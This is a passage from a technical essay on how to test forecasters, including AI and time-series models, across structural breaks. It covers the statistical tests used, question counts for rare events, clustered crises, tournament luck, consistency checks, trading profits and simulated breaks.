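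Ignoring the correlation isn't safe either. Martins and Perron simulated equally accurate forecasters whose loss differences were strongly correlated from one date to the next. With the same light allowance for correlation, the tests wrongly found a difference about 70% of the time. Choosing the allowance from the data reduced false alarms to between 5 and 10%, but made real changes harder to detect. In one design, the fluctuation test's detection rate for a change in the lead peaked at about 85%, then fell to about 70% when the change was much larger.

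Martins and Perron recommend a different test, UDmax, which searches for up to five dates on which the average loss difference changes. It measures the noise around the average for each period between those dates, so a large change doesn't inflate the noise estimate. In their simulations, a larger change was always easier to detect. UDmax tests only whether a lead has changed, so an evaluator who finds no change should then test whether one forecaster had a constant lead. When Martins and Perron re-examined Giacomini and Rossi's exchange-rate results, they found strong evidence that relative accuracy had changed for the pound, but they found no evidence that the interest-rate model was significantly better than the "no change" forecast in any part of the period.

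A short, violent crisis causes a more extreme version of the same problem. Suppose two forecasters tie on every date except one, when the difference is a huge number $D$. The average is $D/T$ and the standard deviation is about $D/\sqrt{T}$, so

$$DM \approx \frac{\sqrt{T}\times D/T}{D/\sqrt{T}} = 1 .$$

The statistic stays near 1 and is never significant, however large the miss. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) proves a general version of this result and shows that it also holds if one forecaster has a small, steady advantage the rest of the time.

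The example compares professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US growth with a deliberately poor benchmark, a forecast of zero growth.

| Period | Professionals' typical error as a share of the rival's | Diebold-Mariano statistic | Most extreme fluctuation statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2019 | 22% | −7.27 | −5.83 |
| 2000 to September 2020 | 16% | −1.92 | −2.49 |

Negative values favour the professionals, and the critical values are 2.03 and 3.01. The professionals' relative advantage grew in 2020 because they tracked the collapse and rebound fairly well. Yet adding those three quarters made their clearly significant lead insignificant on both tests. Their much better performance in the pandemic would therefore lead an evaluator who looked only at significance to conclude that they had no proven advantage over a forecast of zero growth.

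A shorter window helps the fluctuation test detect a brief difference in accuracy. In a revised version of the study, Iacone and colleagues simulated a similar case with 80 quarters and a three-quarter crisis. The Diebold-Mariano test detected a difference 0.5% of the time. The fluctuation test detected it 1.3% of the time with a 30% window and every time with a 10% window. However, Giacomini and Rossi's simulations had suggested that windows this short distort the false-alarm rate.

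Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving a brief crisis out of the overall test and examining it separately, which is sound advice as long as the evaluator does examine it. In their method for a crisis with a known date, the evaluator measures how far the crisis's loss difference is from the average, squares that distance, and checks whether it exceeds 95% of the squared distances from ordinary times. If the date is unknown, the evaluator can compare the largest squared difference in a recent period with the largest in an earlier, stable one. With 76 earlier quarters and four recent ones, the recent period would contain the largest value 5% of the time by chance. Both methods can show that the gap between two forecasters was abnormal, but not that the same forecaster would be more accurate in the next crisis.

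The newest test, from Demetrescu and colleagues, uses windows that cover a smaller share of the evaluation period as that period gets longer, with critical values from extreme value theory. It also allows for errors in how forecasters fit their models without requiring the evaluator to know how they fitted them, which is useful for proprietary systems. Applied to the same survey of professional forecasters, it showed that they mostly outperform simple statistical methods in recessions, which tend to be short, and do about as well in calmer times.

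### Tests that depend on an observable state

A moving window works best if the dates on which a forecaster excels are next to each other. Recessions and financial panics are years apart, so a window long enough to include two of them will consist mostly of calm. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, propose grouping the dates by an observable condition instead. In the simplest version,

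$$d_t = \mu + \theta\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t \ge \gamma\} + u_t ,$$

where $S_t$ is an indicator such as market volatility, $\gamma$ is a threshold, and $u_t$ is noise. The average loss difference is $\mu$ when the indicator is below the threshold and $\mu+\theta$ when it is above. If volatility had been above the threshold in exactly weeks 9–14 of the invented series, $\mu$ would be −2.5 and $\theta$ would be 8.5, so C would lead by 2.5 hundredths in quiet weeks and D by 6 in volatile ones.

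The null hypothesis is that $\mu$ and $\theta$ are both zero. The test estimates the threshold along with the other parameters, so users don't have to know it in advance. But searching for the best threshold makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance, so this test also needs its own critical values. One version allows for a gradual change between states, and another is for forecasters that do better whenever an indicator is far from normal in either direction.

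This method avoids the forecaster's dilemma if the indicator uses only figures available on the forecast date. The evaluator should also choose the indicator beforehand, since trying twenty of them can also produce a lucky result.

Odendahl and colleagues compared two forecasts of US stock returns from 1966 to 2011, one based on the historical average and the other on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Neither the average test nor the fluctuation test detected a difference in accuracy. The state-dependent test showed that the forecast based on interest rates was more accurate when economic growth was low, although the gains were small. The researchers also found that job vacancies and orders for durable goods improved forecasts of industrial production when financial conditions were tight.

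A test like this needs conditions that recur. It can show how accurate a forecaster is in volatile markets if the data include many volatile months, but the lockdowns of April 2020 had no earlier counterpart in the data. The test is therefore better suited to familiar disruptions than to a new kind of structural break.

### Why a parameter break is the wrong thing to test for

Rossi's point that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy follows from a short piece of algebra. Suppose the data follow

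$$y_t = \beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $x$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. A baseline that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2\sigma_x^2 .$$

If $\beta$ doubles from 1 to 2 while the variance of $x$ falls from 4 to 1, the second term stays at 4 and the baseline is as accurate as before. If $\beta$ stays the same but $x$ becomes more variable, the baseline gets worse.

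An informed forecaster that knows $\beta$ and $x$ has an expected squared error of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which is $\beta^2\sigma_x^2$ lower than the baseline's. In the invented figures below, $\beta$ is 1 throughout.

| | Calm | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $x$ | 1 | 9 |
| Informed forecaster's squared error | 4 | 6 |
| Baseline's squared error | 5 | 15 |
| Informed forecaster's lead | 1 | 9 |

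In the recession, the informed forecaster's squared error is 50% larger, but its lead is nine times as large. A test for a break in $\beta$ would find no break. Users need to know both how wrong the forecasts will be and whether a simpler method would do better, so an evaluator has to report the two changes separately.

### Absolute accuracy over time

The moving-window idea also works for a single forecaster with no rival. If a forecaster makes good use of its information, its errors should average zero and be unrelated to its own forecasts. The evaluator can test this by fitting

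$$y_t - f_t = \alpha + \beta f_t + u_t ,$$

where $f_t$ is the forecast, and checking whether $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero.

Rossi ran this test on forecasts of US inflation by the Federal Reserve and by private professionals. Over the full period, the p-values were about 0.8, so the test showed no sign of a problem. But both sets of forecasts had been too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980, and the errors had cancelled out. When Rossi repeated the test in moving windows with suitable critical values, the test rejected both sets.

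### What recessions reveal about complex models

*Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020) is the largest study of relative accuracy across the business cycle. It compares two models' forecasts of 216 US economic indicators from 1985 to 2018. The simple model used an indicator's own last four quarterly values. The complex one, a dynamic factor model, added five common factors summarising the movements of about a hundred other series.

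| | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model better, whole period | 50% of indicators | 46% | 48% |
| Complex model better, expansions | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| Complex model better, recessions | 62% | 63% | 69% |

The complex model was usually less accurate than the other model in expansions and more accurate in recessions, although both models' errors tended to be larger in recessions. Over the whole period, the two appear about equally accurate. For 67 to 81% of the indicators, depending on the horizon, the full-period figure overstated the complex model's relative performance in expansions and understated it in recessions. Testing only in calm periods can therefore hide a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

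An average can mislead in different ways for different indicators. Each figure below is the complex model's typical error divided by the simple model's for forecasts one quarter ahead, so a value below 1 means the complex model was more accurate.

| Indicator | Whole period | Expansions | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Hours worked | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.56 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
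| Consumer prices | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

For GDP, the average obscures a considerable advantage in recessions. For hours worked, the complex model is more accurate on average, although it is slightly worse in expansions, which make up most of the period. For consumer prices, the models are equally accurate in expansions, but the complex one is a third worse in recessions, so a test confined to expansions would not show the difference.

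Calm quarters don't necessarily dominate the average, even though they outnumber recession quarters. A period's influence depends on its length and the size of its loss differences, and squaring the errors gives large misses a lot of weight. For about 75% of the indicators, the model that performed best over the whole period also performed best in the recessions.

The size of the recession advantage is uncertain for several reasons. The National Bureau of Economic Research dates recessions partly by output and employment, so grouping forecasts by those dates partly groups them by outcome, which could favour a model that tends to be pessimistic. The forecasts relied on a dataset compiled long after most of the events, and the period contains only three recessions. Siliverstovs and Wochner replaced the most extreme values, including some of the outcomes being forecast, before running the test.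 This affected less than 0.25% of the data, but a test of forecasts in crises should keep such values.

The main finding is nevertheless fairly credible. Demetrescu and colleagues used moving windows, which don't depend on anyone's recession dates, and found a similar pattern for professional forecasters. Neither study can show whether today's machine forecasters share the pattern, since a dynamic factor model is an ordinary statistical model with a few added inputs.

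### Traffic that switches between flowing and jammed

Some direct evidence exists for time-series foundation models, though it concerns road traffic rather than economies. Wang and colleagues tested Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai on two standard traffic-speed datasets, from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They picked road sensors that had often recorded congestion in the training data and gave each model 14 hours of history. They compared the models with a historical lookup, which takes the current speed and draws from the speeds that followed it in the past.

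The team classified each forecast period as free-flowing if every speed in it was above 55 miles per hour, congested if every speed was below 25, and a transition otherwise. The results are for forecasts an hour ahead.

| | Average error, all periods (mph) | Average error, transitions (mph) | Transition outcomes inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, three models | 5.8–6.2 | 9.7–10.0 | 68–80% |
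| Los Angeles, historical lookup | 12.9 | 9.5 | 82% |
| Bay Area, three models | 3.0–3.1 | 11.0–11.3 | 55–72% |
| Bay Area, historical lookup | 3.1 | 11.1 | 82% |

The models' absolute accuracy got much worse in transitions, as the complex model's did in recessions, but their relative skill fell while the complex model's rose. In Los Angeles, they beat the lookup by about 7 miles per hour overall but were slightly worse than it in transitions. In the Bay Area, they had almost no lead overall, so Wang and colleagues' statement that the lookup is far less accurate overall holds only for Los Angeles.

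The team sorted the periods by the speeds that actually occurred, which weakens these findings because it selects on the outcome. Suppose traffic is flowing at 60 miles per hour on 100 occasions, and that it stays near 60 on 90 of them and collapses to 15 on the other ten. A forecaster that gives a narrow 90% interval around 60 every time is calibrated, because its intervals contain 90 of the 100 outcomes. But they contain all the free-flowing outcomes and none of the collapses. Coverage of 55% in transitions therefore doesn't prove that the intervals were badly calibrated, and some increase in the error was inevitable. The lookup draws directly from past outcomes, so it ought to be roughly calibrated, yet its intervals contained only 82% of transition outcomes, which suggests that the sorting affected the results.

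The models probably also have a real fault. When traffic could either hold or collapse, speeds are likely to be around 65 or around 15 and seldom stay in between. The team found that all three models instead centred their intervals on middling speeds. To correct this, the team replaced some of each model's simulated outcomes with draws from the historical record, replacing more of them when a switch was likely. Coverage in transitions rose by 3 to 16 percentage points, with the largest gain for Chronos-Bolt in the Bay Area, from 55% to 71%, but the intervals became roughly 50 to 80% wider.

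For that correction, Wang and colleagues had already estimated the chance of a switch from each sensor's current speed, using only training data. Sorting the forecasts by that chance would be a better test, because it would group the collapses with the times when traffic could have collapsed but kept flowing. Coverage well below 90% in that group would be good evidence that the models are overconfident when traffic is at risk of collapsing.

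## Telling skill from luck when breaks are few

A forecaster that did well in one crisis may simply have been lucky, and a test with two or three breaks can rarely rule this out. Questions about rare events carry little information even when they are independent, and questions settled by the same crisis are correlated.

### How many questions rare events need

Suppose that many independent events each have a 2% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 2%, which is right, and another always says 1%. On any question, the first forecaster's lead over the second can take only two values: $\Delta_1$ if the event happens and $\Delta_0$ if it doesn't. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give the mean and variance of this lead when the true chance is $p$:

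$$\text{mean} = \Delta_0 + p(\Delta_1-\Delta_0) , \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)(\Delta_1-\Delta_0)^2 .$$

Over $n$ questions, the average lead has a standard error of $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$. The expected lead therefore equals two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{4\times\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2} .$$

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lead if the event happens | $\ln(0.02/0.01)=0.693$ | $0.99^2-0.98^2=0.0197$ |
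| Lead if it doesn't | $\ln(0.98/0.99)=-0.0102$ | $0.01^2-0.02^2=-0.0003$ |
| Average lead | 0.0039 | 0.0001 |
| Standard deviation of the lead | 0.098 | 0.0028 |
| Questions needed | about 2,500 | about 3,100 |

The better forecaster leads on the Brier score if more than 1.5% of the events happen, and on the log score if more than about 1.44% do. In a test of 100 questions, it needs at least two events to lead on either score. There is a 40% chance that fewer than two happen and the worse forecaster wins.

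Even with 2,500 questions, the observed lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, so a careful evaluator would want more. Detecting the difference in four tests out of five takes about 5,000 questions with the log score and 6,200 with the Brier score, according to the standard formula that Miller (2024) recommends for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

When one forecaster gives the true probability $p$ and the other is off by $\delta$, the Brier calculation reduces to $n=16p(1-p)/\delta^2$. For coin tosses and an error of ten percentage points, this gives 400 questions. MacKay (2025) reaches the same figure in *Who has the best probabilities?* and adds that the mistaken forecaster would beat a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions. Rarer events need far more questions. Before the L'Aquila earthquake, the estimated chance of a large shock nearby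 was about 0.1%, according to Serafini and colleagues. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% would take about 51,000 questions with the log score.

Large errors are much easier to detect. If a type of alarm leads to a crisis 20% of the time and a forecaster always gives a 2% probability, about 45 independent alarms are enough to detect the error with the log score and 79 with the Brier score. A test may therefore expose a forecaster that largely ignores real warnings, but it is unlikely to reliably rank two that both give them substantial weight. *Forecaster's Dilemma* found that threshold-weighted scores add little power to detect such differences.

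### Why hundreds of questions can amount to a few

Questions that one crisis settles together, like share-price forecasts for 30 companies in the same crash, are not separate pieces of evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' values, cites a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys. With $n$ questions in groups of $m$, the effective number of questions is

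$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(m-1)} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a forecaster's leads on two questions from the same group. Take 1,000 questions from five crises, 200 from each. If $\rho$ is 0.2, they are worth about 25 independent questions. If it is 0.5, they are worth ten, and if it is 1, they are worth five. Adding questions can't raise the effective number above the number of crises divided by $\rho$.

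The correction for grouped questions can be large even in ordinary tests. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that allowing for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard remedy of resampling whole groups. Suppose a forecaster and a rival answer 20 questions in each of five invented crises. Within each crisis, the forecaster's lead has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions.

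| Crisis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the rival (Brier score) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

An evaluator who treats the 100 questions as independent gets a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.063, which looks like clear evidence of skill. To resample crises instead, the evaluator draws five at random, allowing repeats, keeps every question from each, and calculates the average lead. Across the 3,125 possible draws, the middle 95% of averages run from −0.012 to 0.092. This range includes zero, so the forecaster may have no advantage.

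Even this interval is too narrow, because five crises give only a rough idea of how much crises differ. A t-interval, which allows for that, runs from −0.044 to 0.124. *GYROval* mentions a rule of thumb that the usual corrections for grouping need about 50 groups, and that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8 to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the groups for small tests, though no model can replace data from more crises.

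If crises in general differ as much as these five do, we would need about a dozen crises for a true lead of 0.04 to equal two standard errors. Asking more questions in each crisis would hardly reduce that number.

### The best of many entrants

A bot that raises an alarm at random in one month out of ten has a 1% chance of having an alarm up at both of two breaks. If 100 such bots compete independently, the chance that at least one of them calls both breaks is

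$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\% .$$

With 527 bots, the number of entries Dominus counted on ForecastBench, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is over 99%. Real bots often share a language model and so raise their alarms together. This makes it less likely that any bot succeeds by luck, but when one does, several others will often succeed with it and seem to confirm its forecast.

One superforecaster made a similar objection to ForecastBench, where the organisers test several AI systems every two weeks against a fixed human score. Good Judgment quotes the superforecaster as saying that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This is right about systems whose true skill is close to the mark. A much weaker system is unlikely to reach it by luck on a test with many independent questions, but easily could on a test with only two or three breaks.

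The usual correction demands stronger evidence as the number of entrants grows. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, applies Holm's method to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. With 100 entrants, the best result needs a p-value below 0.05/100, or 0.0005. A random alarm-raiser has a 0.001 probability of calling three breaks and a 0.0001 probability of calling four. So a bot would need to call two breaks to be convincing if tested alone, but four if it were the best of 100.

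Luck matters at the top of a ranking even when contestants differ greatly in skill. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won. Their forecasts were nearly the same, so their scores were too. The errors of less accurate contestants varied more, and a few of them beat the most accurate contestants because their errors happened to lean towards the outcomes.

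The result weakens when no contestant is close to perfect. If even the best contestant is typically off by 15 points, better forecasters still win more often, but less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also points out that the simulated errors were independent, while real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

MacKay won a World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York by 0.002 on the Brier score, probably through luck. MacKay suggests that a margin of about 0.02 would have been convincing over the contest's 64 matches.

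### Betting everything on one shared unknown

An entrant can also improve its chance of ranking highly by gambling with its forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions faced 30 weaker opponents. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of its forecasts. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful type of entrant was a skilled forecaster that changed its forecast closest to 50% to either 0 or 100% at random.

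The outcomes in those simulations were independent, so the incentive faded as the number of questions grew. Paleka and colleagues show that it persists when many questions depend on one unknown. In their example, a single hidden flip of a fair coin sets the chance of Yes to either two-thirds for every question or one-third for every question.

| Forecaster | Log score if Yes is likelier | Log score if No is likelier | Average |
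|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always says 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Honest, always says 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster scores best on average, but adding questions makes it more likely that one of the gamblers comes first, and with enough questions the honest forecaster almost never does. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone forecasting American politics in September 2024. That person would have had the best chance of topping a ranking by assuming one candidate would win the presidential election and answering every other question accordingly.

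Whether a structural break will happen is an unknown of the same kind. If a break has a 10% chance, a forecaster that rules it out will win nine tests in ten. In the tenth, a forecaster that assumed the break was coming will win and look like the only one that understood the danger. The forecaster that gave the break a 10% chance loses to one of these two every time. This can happen without bad intentions, because with enough entrants some will make each assumption anyway. Paleka and colleagues note that nobody has yet established whether current language models behave this way.

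A single company can create the same problem, for example by testing 100 versions of a system on the same past crises and publishing the best. If the versions are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best will seem about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. With the standard error of 0.027 from resampling the invented crises, that is a spurious lead of about 0.07.

Finance researchers call this backtest overfitting, and Paleka and colleagues recommend learning from the finance research on it. One common check is to divide the history into blocks, choose the best version on half of them, and see how it ranks on the rest. If the chosen version often ranks below the median across different splits, the selection mostly reflected luck. The check works poorly when the history contains only two crises, since each half may then contain one crisis or none.

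### What helps, and what each remedy assumes

The most direct remedy is to test on several separate crises. Paleka and colleagues recommend non-overlapping periods, each with its own as-of date, so that no single unknown affects more than one of them. In the hidden-coin example with three periods, a gambler would have to guess right in all three to beat the honest forecaster, a one in eight chance. With ten periods, it would have to guess right in at least eight, a chance of about 5%, so a few out of 100 gamblers would still finish ahead. The remedy also assumes that success in one crisis is evidence of skill in the next, which may not hold if one is a bank run and the other a pandemic.

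Some evidence suggests that skill persists on ordinary questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which analyses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, reports that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. An evaluator could test whether skill also persists in break periods by picking the bot that did best on some crises and scoring it only on the others.

Registering entries in advance deals with selection, provided the list is complete. Each developer should name one main entry and state how many versions it tried, because private trials distort a result as much as public ones. The organiser must either trust that number or keep the test questions secret until the entry is final.

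Pooling countries increases the number of breaks, but it assumes that the breaks happen independently. Currency collapses and coups are often local, but a pandemic or a global recession hits many countries at once. If leads in different countries have a correlation of 0.5 during such an event, 63 countries provide only as much evidence as about two independent ones. It therefore makes sense to treat all the countries that a global shock hits as one group. Pooling also assumes that a forecaster's skill carries over from one country to another, which the evaluator can check by comparing results across regions.

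Scoring the intermediate steps of a forecast can help a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose that a 2% chance of a banking crisis combines a 20% chance of severe strain in lending markets with a 10% chance that the strain turns into a crisis. If a rival says 1% because it puts the chance of strain at 10%, the log score needs about 210 questions on strain to separate the two forecasters, compared with 2,500 questions on crises themselves.

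But if the rival agrees about how likely strain is and gives it only a 5% chance of becoming a crisis, the evaluator needs about 470 episodes of strain, which takes about 2,400 of the original questions. Intermediate steps save time only when forecasters disagree about the early, common ones. Treating success on those steps as evidence about the last one assumes that both require the same skill and that the next crisis will follow the same path.

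### Consistency checks that need no outcome

An evaluator can also look for contradictions between a forecaster's answers without waiting for any event. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks. The simplest is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. The team measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's answers. If $a$ is the probability given to the event and $b$ the probability given to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

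$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right) .$$

Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give a violation of 0.01. Answers of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but their violation is 0.057. The measure therefore penalizes the same gap more when an answer is near 0% or 100%, which is useful for rare events.

One of the ten checks suits structural breaks particularly well. A forecast should equal the average of what the forecaster would say with and without some other event, weighted by that event's probability:

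$$P(A) = P(A\mid B)\,P(B) + P(A\mid \text{not } B)\,(1-P(B)) .$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a break a 15% chance, and gives high inflation an 80% chance if the break happens and a 4% chance if it doesn't. Its overall forecast for high inflation should then be 15.4%. If it answers 4%, it has left out the chance of a break. But a forecaster that ruled out the break could answer 4% and pass this consistency check, so the evaluator should also look at the probability it gave to the break.

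How closely consistency tracks accuracy depends on the check and the set of questions. The team compared violations with Brier scores across forecasters built on models from 2024. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news stories. For the check on opposites, it was 0.60 and −0.36, and for the weighted-average check above, 0.20 and −0.11. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of the link. A forecaster that always answers 50% would pass several of the checks.

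Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions and saw no reliable improvement in accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and a news search. They trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning on related questions and revise all the answers together, which reduced contradictions by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. When they just asked a language model to reconcile the answers, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

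Neither study tested forecasts around breaks. A contradiction is good evidence that at least one answer is flawed, so consistency checks are worth running on questions about future crises that nobody can score yet. Passing them is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster's answers can be consistent with each other and still assume conditions that ended with the break.

### Large trading profits

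Live trading avoids leaked answers, and Paleka and colleagues recommend it as a final test of a forecasting system. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, reports that an AI from the company Preseen turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

Luck is a poor explanation for a 57,000-fold gain. If a trader has no advantage and bets at fair prices, the expected value of its account never grows. Its chance of a gain that large is therefore at most 1 in 57,000, whatever betting system it uses. Even among 1,000 such traders, the chance that any of them gains that much is under 2%.

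But the profit doesn't show what the AI was good at. Yang and colleagues treat market returns as a measure of advantage over the market's consensus, which is different from accuracy or calibration. MacKay explains that if a gambler bets the share of its money that maximises long-run growth, the logarithm of its total gain equals the sum of its leads over the bookmaker on the log score. The logarithm of 57,000 is about 11, which over 3,000 bets, or roughly 100 a week, is an average lead of 0.0037. That is slightly less than the lead of the forecaster that said 2% over the one that said 1%. This is only a rough guide, because real bets overlap and small markets can't absorb large stakes, but a small advantage on thousands of ordinary questions could produce the whole profit even if no break occurred.

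Astral Codex Ten's account fits that explanation. AI systems can search hundreds of markets a week for small mispricings that a person would need hours to find. The founder didn't expect to repeat the gain, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Preseen's bot also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup but was around 40th midway through the summer one, which suggests that luck still matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions.

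A trader can make steady profits by underestimating the chance of a break. Suppose it sells contracts that pay $1 if a crisis happens, at 3 cents each, when the true chance is 5%. It will lose money in the long run, but it keeps the 3 cents whenever no crisis occurs. If breaks arrive at random once every two years on average, it has about a 75% chance of getting through seven months without one.

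Profits also depend on the other traders. Serafini and colleagues prove that a score based on bets between earthquake forecasters is in general improper, and that the direction of its bias depends on who takes part. A bot may profit in a crisis because other traders are slow to react to news. That would be good evidence that the bot adapts quickly, but not that it foresaw anything.

To judge a bot's skill during structural breaks, an evaluator would need the dated record of every trade and open position, including those of bots that the company abandoned. Grouping the profits by crisis would show whether they came from one lucky bet on an unlikely event. The positions held on the day before each break would show whether the bot had allowed for the possibility of a break.

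## Testing on simulated breaks

Real structural breaks are too rare to show whether a forecaster is skilled or lucky, and most current models have trained on data from after the famous breaks. A simulator can generate thousands of new breaks whose outcomes appear in no training data.

Time-series models, like language models, need to be tested on data they haven't seen in training. In an audit cited by Ebrahim and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues (2025) checked 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series foundation models. Only about 6% were absent from every model's training data. Even an overlap of 0.1% could change a model's average percentage error by 8 to 29 points. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye note in *Severe but Harmless* (2026) that the standard Bay Area traffic dataset is in the training collection released with Moirai, a model that researchers have tested on Bay Area traffic.

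### Designing the break

A simulated series can be as simple as

$$y_t = \ell_t + J g_t + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\ell_t$ is a slowly drifting level, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, $J$ is the size of the break, and $g_t$ is 0 before the break and 1 afterwards. Ebrahim and colleagues started the level at 100, gave the noise a standard deviation of 2, and set $J$ to 20. *FinStressTS* (2026) offers a more realistic process for financial data. Its simulated firms share a market regime (up, stable or down), which stays fixed for a block of time and may then switch at random. A break therefore hits every firm at once, though not equally hard.

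An evaluator testing adaptation to a past break should directly control how many observations follow it. Ebrahim and colleagues always placed the jump 70% of the way through the history, so their 24-step histories had about seven observations after it and their 200-step histories had 60. A forecaster that did better on the longer histories could have benefited from more data overall or from more time to adapt after the jump.

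The type of break matters as well as its size. *RG-TTA* (2026) uses eight scenarios, including a reversed trend, slow drift, rapid switching, a shock followed by recovery, and a stable series for comparison. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) temporarily multiplies the noise by 1.5 or 2 without changing the level. Its hardest scenario changes the shape of the seasonal cycle but keeps the average the same. To make a break gradual, the evaluator can let $g_t$ rise from 0 to 1 over several steps.

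Warning signs should be informative but imperfect. Suppose 10% of series break, and a warning precedes 80% of the breaks but also appears in 20% of the other series. The chance of a break is then $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or 31%, after a warning and 2.7% without one. A good forecaster's probabilities should match these. For a language model, the warning could be a passage in an invented report, like the game reports in FBSim.

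Knowing the true chance $q$ removes most of the luck from scoring, because the expected Brier score of a forecast of $p$ is exactly $(p-q)^2$ worse than that of a forecast of $q$. It took about 3,100 questions about real events to tell a correct forecast of 2% from a mistaken 1%, but in a simulation the evaluator can see the mistake in a single forecast.

Every series with a break needs a counterpart without one, made from the same random numbers but with $J$ set to zero. The two series are identical until the break, so any later difference between them comes from the break alone. *SynForecast* (2026) likewise recommends varying one factor at a time and holding the others fixed. When the break comes after the forecast date, the series need to be weighted to match the true break rate. With equal weights, the break rate would be 50%, and a forecaster that correctly expected 10% would seem to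 underestimate the risk.

Scaled errors can distort the comparison between twins. Evaluators often divide a forecaster's error by the average step-to-step change in the history, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that such measures mislead when the history contains a break. In the example above, one jump of 20 in a 24-step history raises the average change from about 2.3 to 3.1. The same forecast error then looks 25% smaller on the series with the break, so it's safer to compare twins in original units.

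### TimesFM-3 by average and by worst case

Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 with five classical forecasting methods on 7,200 simulated series. They used 200 series for each of the 36 combinations of nine processes and four history lengths. Only one of the processes had a sudden break. Each method forecast the next 12 steps. The team divided each method's average error by the lowest average error for the same combination, so the best method scored 1.

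The last column below shows the same calculation for their published errors on the series with a break. ARIMA is a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past values and errors, and Theta is a simple method that won an earlier forecasting competition.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio, all processes | Worst ratio, series with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
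| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.12 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 1.05 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 1.73 |
| Last value, or last year's for seasonal data | 1.20 | 5.65 | 1.16 |

TimesFM-3 and ARIMA are almost tied on the median, but TimesFM-3 is much safer in the worst case, which matters to someone who has to choose one method before knowing what the data will do. Four other foundation models had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so not all foundation models are this safe.

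But little of that advantage has to do with breaks. ARIMA's worst result came from seasonal data with only two years of history, and its worst ratio excluding such data was 1.62. On the series with a break, exponential smoothing did as well as TimesFM-3, and even repeating the last value was at most 16% worse than the best method. A single clean jump is easy to follow once it has happened, so a test limited to such jumps will show little difference between forecasters.

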